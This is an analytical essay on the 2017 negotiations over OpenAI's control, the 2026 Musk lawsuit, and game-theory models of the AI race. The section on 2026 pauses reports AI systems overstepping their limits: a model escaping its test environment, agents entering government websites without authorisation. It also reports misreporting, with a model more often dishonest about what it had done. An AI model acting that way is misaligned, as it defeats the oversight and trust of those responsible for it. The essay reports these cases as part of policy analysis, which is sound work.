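In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI suddenly needed far more compute. Until recently, a big cluster had let Google run many experiments at once but not much larger ones, so a small laboratory could keep up. Researchers had now learned to link hundreds of processors to run a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could run in a similar time. Sutskever thought the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times, according to emails released by OpenAI (2024).

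On 12 July he wrote that the hardware for AGI would probably cost less than $10 billion in the end. He wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", including exclusive access to the start-up Cerebras's chips. He thought that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

The first step was much cheaper. Going from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million a year to run them, and Musk alone was giving $5 million a quarter. In November Brockman noted that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster. The founders were preparing for a shortage they expected later, so they still had some freedom to refuse bad terms.

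Musk had doubted the nonprofit from the beginning. In November 2015, a month before OpenAI's launch, he suggested that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. In July 2017 Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI as perhaps "another reason to change course". On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk told the others it was time for the next step.

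### Musk's terms

Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and carried messages between him and OpenAI, sent him a summary of Brockman and Sutskever's worries on 28 August. Their one fixed condition was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. They would accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years, as long as he gave OpenAI enough time. Zilis thought five to ten hours a week would satisfy them. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Musk replied seven minutes later, saying that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

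The talks continued anyway. Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the shares and was "fairly non-negotiable" about it, according to a text message of 4 September. (OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, but the email archive attributes it to Brockman.) According to OpenAI, Musk also insisted on being chief executive.

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He wrote that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against the founders, "we should probably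 lose".

But under Musk's rules nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a newcomer. Once he had filled his four seats, he could have kept the board at seven members, and so kept his majority, for as long as he liked. The others could have blocked his candidates too, but he would still have had a majority. He may have meant what he said about giving up control, but his partners would have had to rely on his goodwill.

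Musk's demand for most of the shares is harder to explain as a wish for control. Zilis asked what power the shares would carry if the board made all the decisions. OpenAI says Musk told his partners on one call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. With 50 to 60% of the shares, he would have reached that sum once OpenAI was worth between $133 billion and $160 billion, if he kept his whole stake. If OpenAI's account of the call is correct, he wanted a great deal of money from AGI, but for a mission unrelated to making AGI safe.

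On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. According to notes of a call that month, Musk talked about turning the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that was also a B-corp (the founders' name for a public benefit corporation) or an ordinary company. His lawyers later quoted only the philanthropic part in court, an omission that OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) criticizes. Musk also said on the call that the nonprofit should continue in some form, and that they had to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

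### The "Honest Thoughts" email

The four men nearly had a deal when, on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They said they had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared losing their partners.

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up their equity and personal control, and make themselves easy to fire. But they couldn't accept a structure that might give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that control, but his behaviour in the negotiation had convinced them that he did. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

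For example, they reminded him that he had said he hated being chief executive but needed the job so everyone would know he was in charge. If they reported this accurately, he wanted the title for recognition, since four of the seven directors would have given him control whatever his title.

Altman wanted to be chief executive too. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they didn't understand why, because his stated reasons had changed. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

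They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for failing to press Musk about control because they thought their own equity was good enough. Because this was awkward to admit to the partners they were bargaining with, it is some of the best evidence about motive in the exchange. Their remarks about Musk and Altman are only interpretations, but they made them more than six years before any lawsuit, while they were still trying to keep both men.

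Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that his earlier terms were no longer available.

Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis soon told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it, and that Altman was taking ten days away to work out how much he could trust them. She also passed on word from Altman that a donor named Holden, presumably the effective altruist Holden Karnofsky, had disliked the for-profit plan and might give more money if they dropped it. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. His enthusiasm for the nonprofit may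 have been sincere, but keeping it was also the best way to raise money at that moment.

### Musk turns to Tesla

According to OpenAI, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever in early October to prove their commitment by giving him two more seats on the nonprofit's board, promising to stay for a certain period and agreeing not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They considered these terms but never accepted them. A few weeks later, he began to argue that OpenAI should merge with Tesla, which would have given OpenAI a $1 billion budget immediately.

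In January 2018 the founders considered selling a new cryptocurrency to the public to raise $10 billion. OpenAI says Musk supported the idea at first. On 31 January he rejected the plan as a threat to everyone's credibility and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work on self-driving cars at Tesla, sent Musk a longer argument that night. OpenAI was burning cash and could not match Google's budget. If it turned itself into a company, it would have to build a product from scratch, and its investors might push it in the wrong direction. Tesla already had the cars and the onboard computers. OpenAI's researchers could help to make the cars drive themselves, and the extra sales would pay for AI research. Karpathy suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever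 with the comment that he was "exactly right". (The judge in Musk's lawsuit later credited the phrase to Musk.)

OpenAI's team didn't want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns didn't fit OpenAI's mission. On 31 January, Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". Musk had used the same phrase in September. Both men evidently saw a good reputation as useful, but Brockman also wrote in his email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He was writing privately to a man who already shared that fear, so he had little to gain by inventing it.

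Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 and told the staff he would pursue AI at Tesla. That December he said that without a dramatic change, the chance that OpenAI would matter was "0%. Not 1%".

### Brockman's journal

The lawsuit made public Brockman's private notes, which Musk calls a diary. In one entry, Brockman described the negotiation as the only chance "to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose. Then he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sources disagree about the entry's date, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), places it in September 2017, the same month as Musk's terms and the "Honest Thoughts" email.

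The terms explain why Brockman was calculating what his stake could be worth. Zilis thought that Brockman and Sutskever would each settle for about 6% of the company, a little more than a tenth of Musk's stake. A 6% stake is worth $1 billion when the company is worth about $17 billion. Brockman's first instinct had been an equal split, which would have given him a quarter of the shares, ignoring any for employees and investors. That stake would have been worth $1 billion at a company value of only $4 billion. He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics". So when he and Sutskever offered by email to give up their equity for Musk's sake, Brockman, at least, cared more about the equity than the email suggested.

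On 6 November, after talking to Sutskever over breakfast, Brockman recorded their conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they had turned it into a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", but that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to steal the nonprofit from him by converting it without him. A few days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

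OpenAI has published more of the November entry. Brockman listed three options in order: a B-corp with appropriate controls, a nonprofit with lots of funding, and quitting to do something of their own. He also preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. OpenAI reads the passage about lying as Brockman's reason for not accepting Musk's October terms, and says Musk and his staff knew Brockman and Sutskever preferred a B-corp. That reading is plausible, since Brockman was telling himself not to make a promise he might break. But he and Altman had both assured Musk in September that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In a passage quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI lawsuits, Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could take the notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive Musk.

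Brockman later agreed under oath that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*. The admission is credible because it supported Musk's accusation that he had enriched himself at a charity's expense, but the word "secondary" helped him and deserves less trust. He also conceded that he had never given OpenAI the $100,000 he had mentioned in an email asking others to donate, and said he didn't believe Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email.

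### Musk's case and the verdict

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He argues that he was funding a charity while his partners planned a start-up, and some of the evidence supports him. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture in AI hardware. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had no stake in the quarrel with Musk, but he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to bring the researchers together so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

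Altman disclosed part of the change to Musk, sending him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its intellectual property and staff out of the nonprofit.

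Musk's conduct in 2017 weakens his case. He had registered a for-profit OpenAI himself, so he couldn't have objected to one in principle. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she saw evidence that Musk had considered making the change himself, and she called the question of whether his gifts had created a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She sent the case to trial in January 2026, but that wasn't a finding that Musk was right, because a judge at that stage has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion, which was Musk.

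The trial began in late April. By its second week, both sides seemed to be giving up the moral high ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026).

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The jurors decided only whether he had met the legal deadline, not whether his allegations were true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk had complained publicly as early as September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, more than three years before he first sued. Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict, saying substantial evidence supported it.

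The verdict therefore isn't evidence of why anyone acted as he did in 2017. Musk is right that the jury didn't rule on the merits, but he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and the jury didn't find that either. He announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Even if he wins, the case will probably go to another trial, because no jury has yet considered his main claims.

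Musk's reasons for suing OpenAI are as mixed as his reasons for leaving it. Shortly before the trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit, so he wasn't after the money by then. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, which would have badly weakened a competitor of his own company, xAI.

### What each of them was prepared to give up

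By late 2017 the founders had four main options:

| Option | Who would be in charge | What Brockman and Sutskever would own | Money for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company on Musk's terms | Musk, at least at first | Perhaps 6% each | About $100 million at the start, or more |
| A company without Musk | The other founders | Probably much more | Investors, though Musk might start a rival |
| The nonprofit | Its board | Nothing | Tens of millions in donations, perhaps hundreds |
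| A merger with Tesla | Musk | Presumably some Tesla shares | A budget of $1 billion at once |

All three explanations predict that the founders would want some kind of company, so the useful evidence is which arrangements each founder rejected.

Musk turned down every arrangement that wouldn't have put him in charge. The company, the nonprofit with extra seats and the merger with Tesla would all have given him more control than he had. On 20 September his partners offered him nearly everything except permanent control, and he ended the talks without asking what limits they had in mind. OpenAI says he later declined several offers of shares in its capped-profit company. Someone who mainly wanted money would have taken them. In 2017, when shares came with control, he had demanded more than half of them, so he seems to have cared less about shares without it.

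Musk's behavior also has more charitable explanations. He may have refused the shares because he disapproved of the new company. His partners had also told him at the last minute that they feared he might become a dictator, and many people would leave a negotiation after hearing that. OpenAI says he wanted full control because not having it had hurt him before, and PayPal's board did replace him as chief executive in 2000.

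In his November notes, Brockman asked why Musk wouldn't risk his own money on AGI if he really expected it to arrive before a city on Mars and change everything. This was a good test of Musk's beliefs. Musk was worth roughly $20 billion at the time, so his $38 million contribution was about 0.2% of his wealth. Most of that wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares, and selling them would have weakened his hold on both companies, but someone who put AGI first would have accepted that.

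Musk did believe in the danger, though. He was by far the largest donor in OpenAI's early years, and he paid almost $10 million towards its offices after leaving the board, even though he thought OpenAI had no chance of catching Google. Love of power or money doesn't explain those payments well, but he may have felt bound by an earlier promise.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that when the founders discussed succession, Musk surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Altman testified at the trial that Musk had spoken of passing control to his children. This is the most striking claim about Musk, but it is also among the least certain, because both accounts come from parties he was suing and describe a conversation from more than eight years earlier. Musk may only have been giving an offhand answer to an awkward question, since most owners expect to leave their companies to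 their families. But if he did say it, he wasn't thinking of his control as short-lived.

**Brockman** wanted money, as he said in his journal and again under oath, and he also wanted to be free of Musk. But money alone doesn't explain how he ranked his options. His first choice was a company with proper controls, which would have given him money, freedom from Musk and a better chance of building AGI, so we can't infer from it which of these mattered most to him. His second choice suggests that the mission mattered to him. It was a well-funded nonprofit in which he would own nothing, and he ranked it ahead of a job at Tesla and ahead of quitting to start his own company, although his record at OpenAI would have helped him raise money for one.

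The evidence for ideology is strongest for **Sutskever**. Brockman pointed out to Zilis that Sutskever had given up millions in earnings by leaving Google. In the November notes, Sutskever leaned towards a B-corp but said he could "be made happy in the non-profit world", and he felt it would be morally wrong to push Musk out. He never asked to be chief executive. However, Brockman wrote the notes, and OpenAI chose which parts to print. Sutskever had also signed the confession that financial returns had influenced him and Brockman.

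**Altman** left the least evidence of his motives. He wanted to be chief executive and gave reasons that his partners found inconsistent, which suggests a wish for power or recognition. But they also credited him with holding firm on the long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the subject. He would have had to oppose Musk's terms whether he was protecting the world from Musk or protecting his own place in the company.

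Altman was flexible about the company's legal form. In September he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. According to Brockman's notes of 6 November, he told the other two that his views were weakly held and that they should work out a B-corp if a nonprofit would make them unhappy. Someone who wanted the best researchers to stay would have said the same, whatever his reason for wanting them. By March 2018 Altman was describing a commercial venture to Microsoft, and a year later he became OpenAI's chief executive.

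In the emails released so far, Altman does not answer the question of whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Sutskever had put his doubts about Altman in writing six years before voting to dismiss him.

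## How competition drives founders with different motives to the same conduct

Musk, Altman and Amodei each fell out with someone at OpenAI, and they now run rival companies that behave much alike. All three companies buy as much compute as they can and release new models every few months, though all three men have said they would like the industry to slow down. On the structural view of the race, a company that slows down alone falls behind, so founders keep going whether they want to save the world or get rich.

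### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies are trying to build AGI, and each can go slowly or fast. Going slowly is safe. A company that goes fast always beats a slow rival, but its AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. Each founder values building a safe AGI himself at 100, a safe AGI built by his rival at 40, and a disaster at 0.

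If both founders go slowly, each has an even chance of 100 or 40, for an expected value of 70. If both go fast, the 20% risk reduces that to 56. If only one goes fast, his expected value is 80 (80% of 100) and the other's is 32 (80% of 40).

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets 32, B gets 80 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 80, B gets 32 | A gets 56, B gets 56 |

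Each founder gets 70 if both go slowly and 56 if both go fast, so both would rather go slowly together. But if B goes slowly, A can get 80 by speeding up. If B goes fast, A gets 56 by keeping up and only 32 by holding back. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The founders could have different reasons for valuing a rival's success at only 40. One might expect his shares to be worth that much less if the rival won. Another might hate to see someone else get the credit, and a third might think there was a 60% chance that the rival would misuse AGI. All three would make the same choices, so nobody could tell from their conduct which motive each one had.

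But a founder who values his rival's success at more than 60 no longer gains by racing ahead of a slow rival, although he would still speed up to match a fast one. He would go slowly if he could check that the other company was doing the same. A founder who values his rival's success at 100 doesn't care who wins, so he never has a reason to speed up.

Going fast must also be worth the danger. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, agrees that the companies are racing and say so, but argues that going fast isn't clearly in their own selfish interest. In the example, racing ahead of a slow rival is no longer worthwhile once the risk of going fast exceeds 30%. Musk's and Amodei's published estimates of the danger from AI, 10–20% and 25%, are below that threshold, but it depends on the example's other numbers, which are invented.

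### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a more general version of this game. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety effort, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

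A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is "enmity", the loss a team feels when someone else wins. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The founders in the two-company game had an enmity of 0.6.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety effort by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

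*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If the result is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
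|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. The danger falls as *μ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, rises. With two hostile teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own, doubling *μ* cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Extra teams make the race safer only if each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

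Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. When every team's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety effort equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety effort of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. AI companies publish their models' test scores and are usually a few months apart, so they are close to the situation in which the paper's leading team takes the fewest precautions.

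These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes one winner and one decisive moment, and it leaves out governments and customers. Its teams can't inspect one another or make agreements. The model does show that motives still matter under competition, because they affect *e*.

A founder who wants money will feel less enmity toward a rival if he owns part of it. Google, an investor in Anthropic, should mind an Anthropic victory less than Musk would. A founder who wants to be remembered for building AGI will feel strong enmity toward every rival, since only one team can be first. For a founder who fears misuse, enmity depends on what he thinks of the particular rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. A merger might satisfy the founder who wants money, but it would do little for the one who wants to be remembered unless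 his name came first.

### The chain of distrust from Google to xAI

The model takes the number of teams as given. In AI the number grew largely because founders distrusted the teams that already existed.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, used to be a close friend of Musk's. The physicist Max Tegmark watched them argue at a party in Napa Valley and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page thought digital minds were the natural next step in evolution and would almost certainly turn out well. Musk kept asking how he could be so sure, and Page accused him of being a "speciesist". Musk had given $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so Tegmark isn't a neutral witness.

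Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, and *The New York Times* dates it to the summer of 2015. If the newspaper is right, the quarrel can't have started the chain of events, because Altman had already emailed Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first. But Isaacson also reports that Musk tried to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind before the sale went through in January 2014, and told Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI. Musk's distrust of Page was therefore older than Altman's email, whenever the quarrel took place.

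Altman and Musk were worried about one company controlling AGI, and their first remedy was to have five rich men control it. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in June 2015 Altman proposed a board made up of Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Musk and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

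Competition with Google also influenced how much money OpenAI promised. In November 2015 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and told the others to announce $1 billion.

On 19 February 2016 Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In a race where the danger comes from haste, companies that all overestimate one another will all go too fast, even though the advice is sensible for most businesses. Three days later he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the model's terms, that is an enmity close to 1. His fear was probably exaggerated, since Hassabis was trying around that time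 to get Google to accept independent trustees, but Musk may not have known about those talks.

The next company, Anthropic, came from distrust inside OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Anthropic's founders as researchers alarmed by how quickly OpenAI was moving after it released GPT-3 in 2020. In 2025, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him about leaving, Amodei also gave a more personal reason, saying that a company's leaders had to be trustworthy people with sincere motives.

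Musk, who had left OpenAI after the 2017 dispute over control, incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which he signed, asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" and said that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop, but none of the companies stopped.

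Someone in the two-company game would want everyone to slow down but would speed up if they didn't, so Musk's doing both is weak evidence of the hypocrisy critics accused him of. The stronger objection is that he would have given up nothing in the pause. xAI had no model yet, and the letter would have let it train anything up to the level of GPT-4 while OpenAI waited. His signature is therefore almost no evidence of what he would have done if xAI had been ahead.

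Each of these founders thought he was making AGI safer by giving the world an alternative to someone he didn't trust. In the model, each newcomer usually makes a disaster more likely. A newcomer could offset this by persuading the others to take more care, as Amodei hopes to do, but the model can't represent that kind of influence.

### Who stays in the race

Founders may also resemble one another because those who differed have dropped out. Suppose twenty people could each lead an AI company, and half of them would stop if the danger looked too great. If eight of those ten resign, lose their funding or fall behind, and only two of the others do, eight of the ten people left will be ones who wouldn't stop. An observer might conclude that four in five people in this position are reckless, or that competition has made them so, even though only half of the original twenty were reckless and none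 of them changed.

This is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, which affects who starts a company. Selection goes on afterwards. It removes people at every level:

- Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.
- In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).
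- Intel could have bought 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017. It declined because it didn't expect AI to bring a return soon, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* recounts.

Intel's case shows that selection removes sceptics as well as cautious believers, so the people still building AGI are bound to be unusually convinced that it is coming.

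Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, could probably have raised billions for an AGI company, but he started a nonprofit with about $30 million instead. He and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals in the world. It could help human researchers, or block another AI's proposed action if it estimated that the risk of harm was too high. Investors prefer AI that does the work itself, which is part of why Bengio doesn't run one of the leading companies. If he did, there would be an example among them of a founder who took a different technical path.

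If competitive pressure changes founders, the same founder should become less cautious as his rivals catch up. If competition only selects founders who were already less cautious, each founder should stay much the same while the list of founders changes.

Anthropic provides some evidence that competitive pressure changes founders' conduct. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that commitment in early 2026. *The AI Race*, an unsigned essay on the language of racing, quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its new policy that pausing while others advanced could make the world less safe. The founders were the same people who had made the promise, so selection can't explain the change. The essay attributes it to the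 race metaphor, but Anthropic had real competitors and, by then, investors to satisfy.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, although neither company does so in the two-company game. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment in which the company was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In late September it stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November.

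OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, shortly before its planned October release, although it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026) explains in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that, compared with its predecessor, the model was more often dishonest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking for permission.

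The decision set OpenAI back only about a month, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product as well as a dangerous one. And AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the decision, so it was a good time to look responsible.

The training pauses may also have been less of a sacrifice than they looked. Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with his staff in September, OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free processors to serve customers.

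A small change to the game would explain short pauses. Suppose the two companies face the same choice with every new generation of models, and a disaster ruins only that generation. Each goes slowly as long as the other does, and goes fast for good once the other has cheated. Cheating brings 80 instead of 70 once, and 56 instead of 70 in every later round. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, restraint pays when

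70 ≥ 80 × (1 − *p*) + 56 × *p*,

which means when *p* is at least about 42%. Companies that expect to compete for years can therefore afford to be patient, provided each can see what the other is doing. The arrangement breaks down when someone thinks the next model might be the last one that matters. Founders who believe AGI is very close should find it hardest to hold back.

Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. In September, ABC News reported that Amodei and Altman both thought development needed to slow (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that by December Amodei was willing to consider a temporary halt if other major countries took part, but doubted that such an agreement would last (*Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*). He preferred measures such as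 national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Such statements are easy to make, since even the racers in the two-company game prefer 70 to 56. A founder who meant to cheat would be much less willing to let his rivals' inspectors into his data centres, so a founder's terms for inspection would reveal more about his intentions than his support for a pause.

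Competition explains the industry's pace better than it explains why any one person takes part. Hinton and Bengio had as much reason as anyone to think that AGI was coming, and nothing forced them to build it. As the structural view predicts, their refusal didn't stop the race, but it shows that founders who say they had no choice had to race only if they wanted to stay in front.

### How talk of a race can start one

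Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, even if no real race existed. A real race carried the same risks. They suggested looking for ways to talk about AI that would encourage collaboration.

In the two-company game, whether talk matters depends on how much a founder values his rival's success. A founder who values it at 40 races whatever he hears about his rival. If he values it at 80 and his rival goes slowly, he gets 90 by going slowly and 80 by going fast. If his rival goes fast, he gets 64 by going slowly and 72 by going fast. He should therefore go slowly unless he thinks the chance that his rival will race is above about 56%. If a year of speeches and headlines raises his estimate from 40% to 60%, he speeds up. His rival, who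 has heard the same speeches, also speeds up, which confirms what each expected of the other.

Countries have made this mistake before. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes "mistaken sprints", including the American response to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American experts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had very few, but the United States was already building hundreds. Intelligence about the other side would have made this race less dangerous, although it makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The teams in the model know that they are in a race, whereas the Americans misjudged how fast the Soviet Union was building missiles. The article also warns against complacency, since some sprints are justified.

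### The race with China

China was another rival, and no agreement among American companies could bind it. In July 2017 its government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Musk brought up China's plans with his OpenAI partners that month. That year, Altman also warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. Transformer, which takes the story from *The New Yorker*, adds that one official later concluded the warning was just a sales pitch.

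In 2018, Zuckerberg told the Senate that the US would fall behind China if it restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), this argument became much more common after 2022, and politicians and companies have used it to resist regulation. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

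People who invoke competition with China disagree about what policy it calls for. Amodei wants tight controls on exports of advanced chips so that democracies build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it, since tight controls would weaken Anthropic's competitors and looser ones would give Nvidia more customers. Both may be sincere, but we can learn little about a founder's motives from his fear of China unless it leads him to support something that hurts his business.

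Chinese AI companies are seldom more than a year behind the American leaders, by Amodei's estimate, but that doesn't mean China's government is racing to AGI. The government's main AI strategy concentrates on spreading the technology through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and Transformer found no sign in early 2026 that the government was gathering the country's compute for a single large project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expresses doubt that China and the United States were in such a race at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that goes further and says the real race is mainly among companies based in the United States.

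*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. In 2025, the American plan opened with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

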